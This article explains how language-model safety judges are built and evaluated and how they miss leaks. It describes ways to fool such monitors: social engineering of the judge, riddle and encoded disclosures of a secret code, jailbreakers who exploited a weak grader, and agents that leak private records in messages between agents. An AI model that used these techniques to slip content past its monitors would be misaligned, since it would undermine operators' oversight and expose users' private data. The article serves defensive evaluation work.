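# Language Models as Safety Judges of Other Models' Outputs, and Their Vulnerability to Manipulation

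## What is a safety judge, and how is one built?

A safety judge is a language model that reads another model's output and decides whether it is safe to release. Companies place them between a chatbot and its users to stop replies that would reveal private information, help someone commit a crime or break the company's rules. Older filters look for fixed patterns, such as a banned word or digits formatted like a card number. A judge considers the meaning of a reply, so it can reject one that contains no banned words, including one that hints at a secret or paraphrases it. Because the judge responds to meaning, the claims a text makes about itself can also influence its decision.

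A shop's customer-service chatbot might have a confidential staff discount code in its instructions. The chatbot needs the code to recognise employees who quote it, but customers must not learn it. When a customer writes in, the chatbot drafts a reply, and a second model reads the draft before the customer sees it. If the draft reveals the code, the software around the two models withholds the draft and sends a standard refusal.

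Here the chatbot is the generator, the model whose outputs the judge checks. The judge's rubric is the set of written instructions that define a violation. The code is the protected content, meaning anything the system must not disclose, such as a password, personal data, a confidential document, or instructions for making a weapon.

A judge's false negative rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies it blocks. The two rates have different denominators, which matters because leaks are rare. Suppose the chatbot writes 100,000 replies in a month and ten of them contain the code. A judge with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would stop nine of the ten leaks, but it would also block about 1,000 acceptable replies, which would make up more than 99% of everything it blocked.

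Social engineering of a judge means changing its verdict through claims, framing or tone, without changing the content it should be judging. The term comes from fraud, where it includes talking an employee into breaking a rule. The shop's customer normally cannot write to the judge directly, but the customer's requests influence the draft it judges, and many judges also read the conversation.

### One check, step by step

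An operator first chooses when the check happens. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation for a gateway that routes requests to language models, describes three modes. The judge can read the customer's message before the generator starts, read it while the generator is working, or read the finished reply, as the shop's judge does. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes two more checks for chatbots that can use software tools. One judge inspects each tool request before it runs, and another inspects the data that comes back.

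The operator must then decide what text to give the judge. In LiteLLM's reply mode, the judge receives the conversation, the reply and the criteria. Other designs provide less text. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a judge that received only the reply, without the question that prompted it. Such a judge cannot tell that the single word "yes" confirms a code the customer has just guessed. A judge that reads the conversation can, but it also reads whatever the customer has written to influence it. The operator must also decide whether to show the judge the code itself.

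The judge receives the rubric along with the text it is judging. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers the company's downloadable safety judge, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short borderline examples. For the shop, the definitions would explain what a staff code is. The criteria would forbid stating the code, spelling it out or hinting at it, but would explicitly allow a reply that only confirms that staff discounts exist. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and asks the writer to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In early testing, rubrics of 400 to 600 tokens worked best (a token is a word or part of one), though the model can give reasonable results with rubrics of around 10,000 tokens.

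Judges usually receive the rubric and the text to be assessed under separate labels. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of judges that apply written policies, reproduces prompts that put the policy for OpenAI's judge in the developer channel and the conversation in the user channel. Another judge, DynaGuard, gets a numbered list of rules followed by a marked-off transcript. The labels mark which part the model should obey and which it should assess, but the model receives both as text and has to keep them apart by interpretation, a weakness that social engineering exploits.

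The verdict can take several forms. The shortest is a single character, 0 or 1, which OpenAI suggests when speed matters more than an explanation. A longer form names the rule the text broke and adds a sentence or two of justification; OpenAI found that requiring a justification makes its model reason more carefully. DynaGuard ends its output with PASS or FAIL. LiteLLM's judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 100, with its reasoning.

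A yes-or-no verdict also has a finer number behind it. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and a developer can read those probabilities directly. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of judges for software agents, told its judge to answer with one token, Yes or No, and then computed a score from the probabilities of the two:

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

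If a judge is asked whether a draft reveals the code, and it gives Yes a probability of 0.06 and No a probability of 0.54, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.1. This ignores the remaining 0.40, which is spread over tokens that are not answers. A judge can instead write its probability as a number. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the judge had to give its reason before the number, so that the number would depend on the reasoning.

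Software then compares the score with a threshold and blocks the reply if the score is on the wrong side. Many systems use 0.50 by default, which can miss violations even when the judge is good. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every acceptable text at 0.10. The model separates the two groups perfectly, but a threshold of 0.50 catches none of the failures. In practice the groups overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable replies. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so it can differ between applications that use the same judge. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a moderation platform, lets the operator set the threshold for each request.

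A score that combines several criteria can pass a reply that completely fails one of them. Cloudera's default rubric for replies gives 50 points to harmlessness, 30 to following the system's instructions and 20 to relevance, and its default pass marks lie between 70 and 75. A reply that politely discloses the discount code is harmless in the ordinary sense and relevant to the customer's question. If it earned full marks on both and nothing for following instructions, a weighted average like LiteLLM's would give it 70, which passes at a mark of 70 and fails at 75. LiteLLM's default pass mark is 80, so no criterion worth 20 points or less can block a reply on its own. An operator with one secret to protect would do better to give the secret its own judge, or nearly all of the weight.

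When a reply fails, LiteLLM can either block it or log the verdict and let it through. A blocked request returns an error that contains the full verdicts, including the judge's reasoning. The shop's software should not pass that error on to the customer, since the reasoning may quote the code. If the judge doesn't answer, or its verdict is too garbled to parse, LiteLLM logs a warning and releases the reply. Engineers call this failing open. It keeps the chatbot running while the judge is down, but replies aren't checked for the code during that time.

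Streaming complicates the last step, because chat services usually show a reply while the generator is still writing it. If the judge needs the complete draft, the service must either hold the reply back until the verdict arrives or cut it off after the customer has begun to read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a judge that instead produces a new score at every token. Each score estimates, from the part written so far, whether the whole reply will turn out harmful, and the stream stops as soon as one crosses the threshold. In a test on 10,000 replies to attempted attacks, 117 had already given away harmful information by the time the stream stopped. Timing also depends on the software around the judge. During a public test of an earlier version, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens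 after the judge had flagged a reply.

Anthropic was guarding against instructions for making weapons, which have many steps, so stopping the output early removes most of their value. A discount code is only a handful of tokens long, and a judge that reacts even one token after the code is complete has already let it through. For short secrets like this, it is safer to hold back the whole draft until the judge has checked it.

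### Kinds of judge and what they cost

The quickest judge to set up is a general chat model with a rubric in its instructions. LiteLLM accepts any chat model in this role, and the operator can rewrite the rubric at any time. Every reply then requires one extra model call. *Our Own Jev* (2026), an account of an organisation building its own judge, measured a large language model that read a recorded session, reasoned in prose and then gave its verdict. The model took 1.77 seconds per session and cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions. At that rate the shop would pay $630 a month for its 100,000 replies, although a reply is usually shorter than a session. The delay may matter more than the cost, because it affects every customer, including the great majority whose replies contain nothing wrong.

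A guard model is a safety judge that a developer has fine-tuned for moderation, meaning trained further on examples of that task. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard, which Hakan Inan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check both the inputs and the outputs of a chatbot against a fixed list of harms. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes the third version as a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model that covers eight languages and has eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A smaller edition has one billion.

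According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, its software gives Llama Guard 3 the user's message, and optionally the chatbot's reply, in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes (S1) to code interpreter abuse (S14). The categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes for the hazards it found. The software returns no score with the verdict, so operators who use it have no threshold to adjust. Llama Guard 4 gives its verdict in the same form, has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. *Safety Reconstructed*, a September 2026 comparison of guard models, tested both versions, and Llama Guard 4 was the newest Llama Guard it included.

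A fixed list suits a company that wants to keep its chatbot away from common kinds of harm. It helps the shop less, because a general list of hazards doesn't mark one particular string of characters as confidential. Some newer guard models try to cover both needs. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one whose built-in categories include "Commercial Secret" and "Personal Privacy". The model's larger variant also accepts a plain-language policy that adjusts what the categories mean.

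OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no fixed list. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with a conventional classifier, which developers train on thousands of examples that people have labelled under some policy. The classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the labelled examples, so a change of policy means new training. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy and the content together each time, and reasons through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. If the shop replaced its discount code with a loyalty scheme, it would only have to edit the rubric. Anyone can download the model, in sizes of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for applications that teenagers use (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

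gpt-oss-safeguard grew out of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. In some of OpenAI's 2025 launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. To keep this manageable, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look, and in some cases runs the reasoning in the background while the user is already reading. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's guide, putting several policies into one prompt also lowers the model's accuracy slightly but noticeably.

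In the autumn of 2026, a much cheaper kind of judge spread quickly. Decision models, as their makers call them, take a question and a passage and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI launched the first, Jev, on September 15 (Kerner, 2026, *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*). Amazon, OpenAI and Cloudflare released rival products within about a month, and so did Microsoft (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls safety classification a canonical task for such models because a system must check every response before a user sees it.

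Decision models are cheaper and faster than chat-model judges because most of a chat model's cost and delay comes from writing its answer. *Our Own Jev* describes one way to build a decision model, which is to leave an existing model unchanged and train a small extra component, called a decision head, to turn its internal state into probabilities after a single pass over the text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave 5,003 grading decisions to Jev and to three inexpensive chat models. Jev cost $0.063 in total and took 29 seconds, while the chat models cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 859 to 6,298 seconds. Across all the set-ups they tried, with Jev and with a second decision model from Perplexity, the chat models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

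Decision models such as Jev do not suit every check. The Java software project Spring (2026) reports an independent study in which Jev came within three points of a leading chat model on tasks where the text contained everything needed for a decision, but fell behind on tasks that required several steps of deduction, as in mathematics or logic. Spring therefore recommends a chat model for checks that need reasoning, general knowledge or a written explanation. A draft that states the discount code outright contains everything needed for a decision, while judging one that conveys the code through a riddle or a cipher probably requires several steps of deduction. Some decision models also accept only short texts. The open model Laya, which *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* tested, takes at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a long conversation.

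It is less clear how well decision models follow a rubric. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites an experiment on hate speech in which adding explicit definitions to the question changed up to 28% of the verdicts without making them consistently more accurate. Where the judge runs also matters. *Our Own Jev* comes from an organisation that rejected a hosted service, partly because its data would have left its premises and partly because the provider could change the model without notice. The first problem is especially serious for a shop that shows its judge the secret code.

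Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested Jev as a filter around a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 970 questions from two public test sets. The test sets label 720 of the questions as harmful. The other 250, such as one about how to choke an opponent in judo, are harmless but contain alarming words. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of the harmful questions and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. When Jev blocked every question that scored at or above a threshold of 0.50, only 2.4% of the harmful questions were answered, but 10.8% of the harmless ones were refused.

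A second arrangement used Jev on replies as well. Questions that scored below 0.30 went straight to the model, and questions at 0.90 or above stayed blocked. For those in between, the model wrote a reply and Jev checked it. Refusals of harmless questions fell to 4.0%, while answers to harmful ones rose to 5.6%. Most of that shift came from letting more questions through. The check on replies, which corresponds to the shop's judge, had a small effect. It read 79 replies and blocked 13. One of the researchers reviewed the 13 by hand and found that seven were harmful and six were not. That is a poor ratio, but the check saw only replies to borderline questions.

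### How developers train a guard model

A developer can train a judge without first collecting thousands of real violations, as Anthropic did with its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025. Anthropic wanted to stop its chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main concern was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The company first tried using general models with written instructions as judges. It switched to fine-tuning because training let it fix weaknesses systematically and a specialised judge needs less computation.

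The work began with a list of rules in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists forbidden kinds of content, such as help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and closely related kinds that are permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted kinds was essential for limiting how many harmless requests the classifiers refused.

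The researchers then turned the rules into training data using a version of Claude that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It wrote questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each, and another model removed any refusals from the answers. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and a further model invented new attacks. They also added a large pool of ordinary, harmless conversations from outside contractors. When a new weakness turned up, they could amend the rules and generate new data without labelling anything by hand.

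Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads only what the model writes, so it cannot interpret a reply in a code that the user set up beforehand. To address this, Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. Later exchange classifiers, which read the output together with the conversation, address this gap more directly.

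The output classifier is a language model with a small added layer that converts its internal state at each token into a harmfulness score. Each training example carried a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. Training penalised the classifier at each token for the difference between its score and that label, which taught it to predict from the early part of a text whether the whole would be harmful. A second penalty, for failing to predict the next word, preserved its general language ability. Because stopping a reply can't be undone, one high score is enough to end it, whatever the later scores would have been. To account for this, the researchers gradually replaced the score at each token during training with the highest score up to that point.

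The team set the thresholds last, searching for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false positives. For example, the false-positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer conversations. The team set these limits because an earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. To improve on it, Anthropic wrote a much longer list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were guarding.

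The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, where harmless and harmful requests look most alike. In automated tests with jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the guarded system refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

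The two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Nearly all of the increase came from processing inputs, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in Anthropic's sample of traffic because they included earlier conversation and documents. Replies averaged about 600 tokens. A judge that read only replies and wrote nothing would have used a small fraction of the added compute.

### Live filters and graders

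The shop's judge is a live filter that decides which of a generator's outputs reach the reader. Developers also use the same kind of model, often with the same kind of rubric, as a grader, which marks outputs after the fact. The marks are used to produce a benchmark score or, as Rao and Callison-Burch note, a reward for training another model. Much of the evidence about judges comes from grading, because researchers can run it on stored texts that already have human labels.

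A filter's mistake releases a secret or annoys a customer, while a grader's mistake distorts a score people later rely on. A grader can spend a minute on each text or evaluate it three times, but a filter has to respond while someone waits. Half the texts in a benchmark may be violations, whereas a filter in daily use processes thousands of acceptable replies for each bad one. A false positive rate that looks modest in grading can therefore produce far more false alarms than correct ones in a filter.

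Anthropic's test of its prototype used language models both to filter answers and to grade them. The company invited 405 people to break through the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. A separate language model graded the answers they obtained by counting how many expected pieces of information each contained. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the most successful participants had often exploited the grader more than the filter. They drew out very long answers, which scored points through their length, or reworded a question until it looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many of these high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest. The published success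 rates therefore partly measure the grader's weaknesses.

Simpler graders make errors too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted refusals by searching replies for 14 stock phrases, which misclassified a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. One of them read 40 of the replies counted as answers to harmful questions and found six to be safe, so their figure of 73.2% for the unfiltered model probably overstates how often it gave real help.

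Results from grading can also make a judge seem more ready for filtering than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models can often replace chat-model judges. Neither of the two they tested was significantly less accurate in more than 6 of 27 comparisons. But the texts being judged included chemistry answers, essays by language learners and chatbot replies, and none was written to get a secret past a judge.

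## How does a judge catch a leak that does not repeat the protected words?

A semantic leak discloses protected content without repeating its exact words, such as through a paraphrase, a hint or an encoded version. Text matching catches exact copies with little compute, but it misses semantic leaks because the characters it searches for never appear. A judge can catch some of them by working out what a reader would learn from a reply.

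Suppose the shop's staff discount code is MAPLE-4827. A customer asks for it, and the chatbot drafts one of four replies:

- a plain leak: "The staff code is MAPLE-4827."
- a reformatted leak: "The staff code is maple - 4827."
- a riddle: "Take the tree on Canada's flag, add a hyphen, then the number before 4828."
- a refusal: "I can't share the staff code, but staff do get a discount."

The plain leak, the reformatted leak and the riddle would all give the customer the code. The refusal is acceptable because the shop's rubric lets the chatbot confirm that staff discounts exist.

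### Text matching

The simplest check searches the reply for the code, character by character. It stops only the plain leak. If the software first removes capitals and spaces from both the code and the reply, it stops the reformatted leak too. *PrivDrift* (2026), which tests whether chatbots leak a user's secrets as a conversation changes topic, uses a check of this kind:

Leak(y, S) = 1 if φ(S) appears in φ(y), and 0 otherwise

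Here y is the reply, S is the secret, and φ is the function that tidies both. When the secret is a number, φ keeps only the digits, so the check finds a card number however the chatbot spaces it. This also joins digits from unrelated parts of the reply, which could cause false alarms for a short secret such as a PIN.

Pattern rules match a secret's format instead of its value, so they suit card numbers and other standardized identifiers. The shop could block any word followed by a hyphen and four digits, but that would also block a product number such as CHAIR-2210. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) tested a looser rule on models that held planted secrets. The rule flags a reply that contains a word such as "code" or "password" along with a string that might be a secret, which can be any unbroken run of eight letters or digits. In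 the shop, it would block the refusal because "discount" has eight letters, but pass the plain leak because the hyphen splits the code into two shorter runs.

An operator can also plant a canary token, a made-up string that exists nowhere else, in a confidential document. If the token appears in a reply, the chatbot has almost certainly copied from the document. But a chatbot can summarise the whole document without copying the token, so its absence is very little evidence that nothing leaked.

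Researchers who count only exact matches can therefore underestimate leakage. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of software agents, found 12 outputs that revealed useful private content even though exact matching had found nothing. In one of them, the model disclosed one item from a protected set, which the matching software missed because it required the full set. The study also describes a model that said it had retrieved confidential records and redacted the values. Like the shop's refusal, that output mentions secrets without revealing any, so a good check should let it pass.

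### Similarity scores

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare a reply with a protected text by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The operator blocks any reply that scores above a threshold. This helps protect a confidential memo, because a paraphrase can score high even if it shares few phrases with the original.

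Cosine similarity is less reliable when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a notice about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" hardly alters the meaning, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

Embeddings do register negation, although results like this have led people to say they cannot. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces part of that belief to the way people write test sentences. Negating a sentence usually adds a word or two, while restating it replaces many, so a naive test confuses the size of the edit with the change in meaning. Restating a sentence moved its embedding further than reversing it did in all 180 naive comparisons. In a controlled design, reversing it had the larger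 effect in 29 of 36 comparisons. However, a filter has to work on ordinary text, where the size of the edit can still dominate the score.

Numbers cause a similar problem. *RAGShield* (2026), a study of falsified figures in government documents, considers embedding models that average the vectors of a text's n tokens. If t tokens change, the average moves by at most (t/n) × B, where B is the largest change in any one token's vector. A code that takes up five tokens in a reply of 200 can therefore shift the average by at most 2.5% of B. This bound assumes that changing one token leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged, which is not strictly true of modern models, but the study's measurements also show little change. When the researcher changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the original and edited passages still had a similarity of 0.9998.

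If the shop compared each draft with the sentence "The staff code is MAPLE-4827", a draft with the wrong four digits would probably score almost as high as the plain leak. The refusal would probably score higher than the riddle because it shares more words with the protected sentence. Any threshold that blocked the riddle would then block the refusal too.

### What a judge adds

To recognise the riddle as a leak, a check has to identify the tree on Canada's flag, subtract one from 4828, and compare the result with the code. A language model can do all of this. It can also tell that the refusal discusses the code without revealing any of it.

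*PrivDrift* combines matching with a judge. If the software finds the secret in a reply, it counts the reply as a leak. The rest go to a Llama model, which receives the secret and the reply and decides whether the reply reveals all or a substantial part of the secret. In the shop, the judge would see only the riddle and the refusal. Matching first saves little money, because most of a chatbot's replies contain no leak and nearly all of them would still reach the judge. But it catches exact copies without relying on the judge.

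The study reports the leak rate from matching alone separately from the combined rate, because the judge can make errors. This is good practice for anyone who measures leaks. The matching rate is a fairly firm minimum, while the difference between the two rates depends on the judge's verdicts.

### A definition of a leak

Feng and Stiller suggest a precise way to define a leak. Let K be the protected set, which contains everything the system must not disclose. Let R be a fixed decoder, a procedure that takes an output and returns what it conveys. An output y is a leak if

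R(y) ∈ K

that is, if decoding the output produces a member of the protected set. R must run in a reasonable time even on long outputs, and there must be an efficient way to test whether something belongs to K.

Each of the checks above corresponds to a different choice of R. Let K be the set of all texts that contain MAPLE-4827. For exact matching, R returns the reply unchanged. For the normalised check, R removes differences in case and spacing. A judge acts as a much more powerful R that restates the riddle in plain words. But it only approximates the definition, because nobody has written down its decoding procedure and it may not decode the same reply correctly every time.

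The definition leaves out any leak that no available decoder can recover, such as a reply in a private code that the customer and the chatbot agreed on beforehand. Feng and Stiller's formal model also excludes leaks that no efficient decoder recognises. A clean result therefore means only that a particular decoder found nothing, and the output may still contain a leak.

R also reads only the output, so it misses a bare "yes" that confirms a guess, and it cannot determine whether the chatbot revealed the code or repeated what an employee had just typed. An operator can fix both problems by giving R the conversation along with the output, which is what an exchange classifier reads.

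The operator also has to decide which fragments of the code belong in K. If K contains only the complete code, a reply that reveals only "MAPLE" does not count as a leak, even though it leaves just 10,000 combinations to try. A check on single replies can still miss a secret that the chatbot reveals one harmless-looking piece at a time.

### Should the judge know the secret?

A secret-aware judge receives the protected content and compares the output with it. A secret-blind judge has to decide without it.

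The judge in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) is secret-aware, meaning that it receives the chatbot's confidential instructions along with the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The judge is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Under its rubric, a leak is any fragment, paraphrase or encoded version of the instructions, or anything else that would let a reader reconstruct them.

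Some leaks are almost impossible to recognise without knowing the secret. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI agents forget facts that users ask them to delete. One simulated user deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical waters, but a model that could read images worked it out from the user's remaining photos, which included a dive watch and a coral reef. A judge that didn't know the deleted fact would have had no reason to treat the model's answer as a leak. Wang and Zhang gave three judges the deleted fact, the question and the answer, and took a majority vote.

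The majority vote of the three judges matched human annotators on 92% of 100 sampled verdicts. When the judges were unanimous, annotators agreed with them between 96% and 100% of the time. When only one judge reported a leak, annotators usually sided with that judge, agreeing with the majority 37.5% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a filter using several judges should treat a single vote for "leak" as a reason to block the reply or ask a person.

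A judge that doesn't know the secret would probably block the shop's plain leak, because the reply presents a string as the staff code. It would probably also block a reply with a wrong code, since it can't tell a wrong code from the real one. In Feng and Stiller's tests, a detector that knew only the shape of the planted codes was right in 56% of its alarms, because the models often produced a string of the right shape with the wrong value. With the riddle, the judge can see that the reply describes a string, but can't tell whether that string is protected.

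A judge recognises disguised leaks better when it knows the secret, but the shop must then put a copy of the code in a second model's context. The judge may quote the code when it explains a verdict, the software may store that explanation in a log, and a company that hosts the judge receives the code with every request. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report that the judge they were developing for personal data tended to repeat its instructions and write long responses, which could leak the data again. They switched to a short, clearly marked prompt that forbade repetition and fixed the answer format.

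Even a judge that outputs only one character can leak information. If it blocks the true code and lets wrong ones through, a customer can get the chatbot to repeat a guess and learn from a block that the guess was right. A judge that blocks everything resembling a code avoids this but raises more false alarms.

The shop could compromise by giving the code to ordinary matching software, which cannot be talked into revealing it, and giving the judge only a description of what staff codes are. The software would reliably catch exact copies, but the judge would have to look for disguised ones without knowing the code.

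### Leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, February 2026) combined matching with a secret-blind judge. The benchmark contains 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task comes with a "vault" of private fields, typically 29, of which the agents need about three. The researchers count a leak when the text's similarity to any of the other fields exceeds 0.72.

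Detection has three tiers. Software first searches for canary tokens, then for standard formats such as social security and card numbers. The last tier is a judge, by default the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B. It receives a segment of text but no values from the vault, so its score must depend more on how private the text looks than on any direct comparison with the protected fields.

Comparing such detectors requires two measures. Recall is the share of real leaks that a detector finds, which equals one minus its false negative rate. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real leaks. The F1 score combines them:

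F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is low whenever either is low. On 1,000 labelled segments, canary matching had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.08, for an F1 of 0.15. Adding the format rules raised recall to 0.18. The judge alone had a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.926, which is a false negative rate of 7.4%. All three tiers together had a recall of 0.934, so matching added less than one percentage point to the judge's recall.

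The threshold of 0.72 was a compromise between missing leaks and flagging harmless segments. At 0.60, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless segments. At 0.85, it missed 21.3% of leaks and flagged 1.2% of harmless segments. At 0.72, it flagged 4.8% of harmless segments.

These rates are best treated as approximate. The researchers chose the threshold using 100 leaks and 100 harmless segments, so the error rates on that set should be whole percentages unless they are averages over several runs. The paper also gives two different false positive rates for the judge on the test set, 4.8% and 6.2%. More reassuringly, a human expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94.

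El Yagoubi and colleagues classified only 226 leaks by type, and about 82% of those were semantic. An agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code, or that a balance exceeds $50,000 instead of giving the exact amount. Both sentences reveal protected information without containing any string from the vault.

The benchmark's main finding is that leaks were more common in messages between agents, which an output check never receives, than in final outputs. The researchers ran the tasks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one agent coordinating the work and another carrying it out. Final outputs contained leaks in 27.2% of 4,979 runs, and messages between the agents did in 68.8%. In a healthcare workflow the researchers audited, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned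 an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

In 2,076 runs, the final output was clean but a message or the agents' shared memory contained a leak. These were 41.7% of all runs and about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper reports that output checks miss 41.7% of violations, but that percentage is calculated from a total that includes runs with no leak.

Whether an internal message counts as a leak depends on the rule. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a strict principle of data minimisation, under which an agent breaks the rule by sharing more than the task needs, even if no outsider reads the message. They do not claim that every such message is a breach. The size of the problem is also uncertain. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, without attackers, messages between agents leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the lower rates to the absence of attacks, but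 the rate in their main runs without attacks was 69.3%.

An operator can reduce internal leaks by checking messages as well as outputs. In a trial on 120 tasks, the researchers added software that removed unneeded vault fields from messages and memory. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed information that the software had removed.

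### When there is no fixed secret

A chatbot might infer a person's religion from other details or repeat a damaging rumour, and no list of protected text would contain that sentence in advance. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) studied three categories of what they call semantic sensitive information: sensitive facts about a person's identity, content that harms a reputation, and false claims that could endanger the public.

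Suleymanov and colleagues collected answers from 13 models to questions drawn largely from fact-checking sites, and tested whether two guard models would flag the sensitive answers. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 0.01, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 0.17. Without protection, 78% of the models' answers contained sensitive information. If the guards were tested on those answers, flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.88, so the low scores mean that the guards rarely flagged anything. The researchers conclude that current guard models fail to detect this kind of leak.

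The result does not support such a broad conclusion. The paper prints the prompts for the researchers' own judges but no policy for the guards. This matters most for gpt-oss-safeguard, which depends entirely on the policy it receives. If its policy did not cover rumours and false claims, we should not expect it to have flagged them.

The labels are also broad, and they came from other language models, with GPT-5 as the main judge. One example in its instructions marks the statement that Albert Einstein was born into a Jewish family as sensitive, with the lowest severity score. Letting that sentence through would not ordinarily count as a failure. When people checked GPT-5's verdicts on 200 unprotected answers, they agreed with it on all three categories only 77% of the time. In the AgentLeak tests, where the private data was more conventional, a Llama Guard filter cut leaks in final outputs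 from 48% to 6%.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested a way to repair answers instead of blocking them. The model first drafts an answer under a safety prompt to write cautiously. An evaluator then reads the question and the draft, quotes any sensitive passages and rates their severity, and an editor rewrites the draft. Evaluation and editing repeat until the evaluator finds nothing more, or for at most three rounds, after which the system returns the latest draft even if problems remain.

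Across the 13 models, the share of answers with sensitive information fell from 0.78 to 0.51. Answer quality, scored by another judge for relevance, correctness and completeness, fell by 9.8%. The safety prompt alone brought the share down to 0.55, and the rewriting loop lowered it by only four more percentage points. The whole method used two to four times as much computing power as a normal answer. The evaluator's instructions also resemble those of the judges that measured the result, so the loop used a definition of success that may never have been included in the guards' instructions.

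Rewriting worked better with some models than others. With GPT-5, the prompt lowered the share from 0.48 to 0.37 and the loop lowered it to 0.28, with little loss of quality. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.19 largely by shortening its answers, from an average of 1,479 characters to 394. Gemma 3 4B still included sensitive information in 90% of its answers after three rounds.

### Personal data in reasoning traces

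Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can contain personal data even when the answer does not. In tests published in March 2026, Ahrend and colleagues put synthetic personal data into prompts for six models and then asked for it back. The models had instructions not to repeat such data. On average, they leaked it in 52.3% of tests with a direct question and in 86.3% when the question asked for step-by-step reasoning.

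The researchers compared five "gatekeepers" that check the text for leaks. The first applied simple pattern rules, such as treating an @ sign as evidence of an email address. The second was a conventional classifier based on word frequencies. The third, GLiNER2, is a small model built to find names, numbers and other entities in text. The other two were judges based on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus.

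| Gatekeeper | Recall | F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
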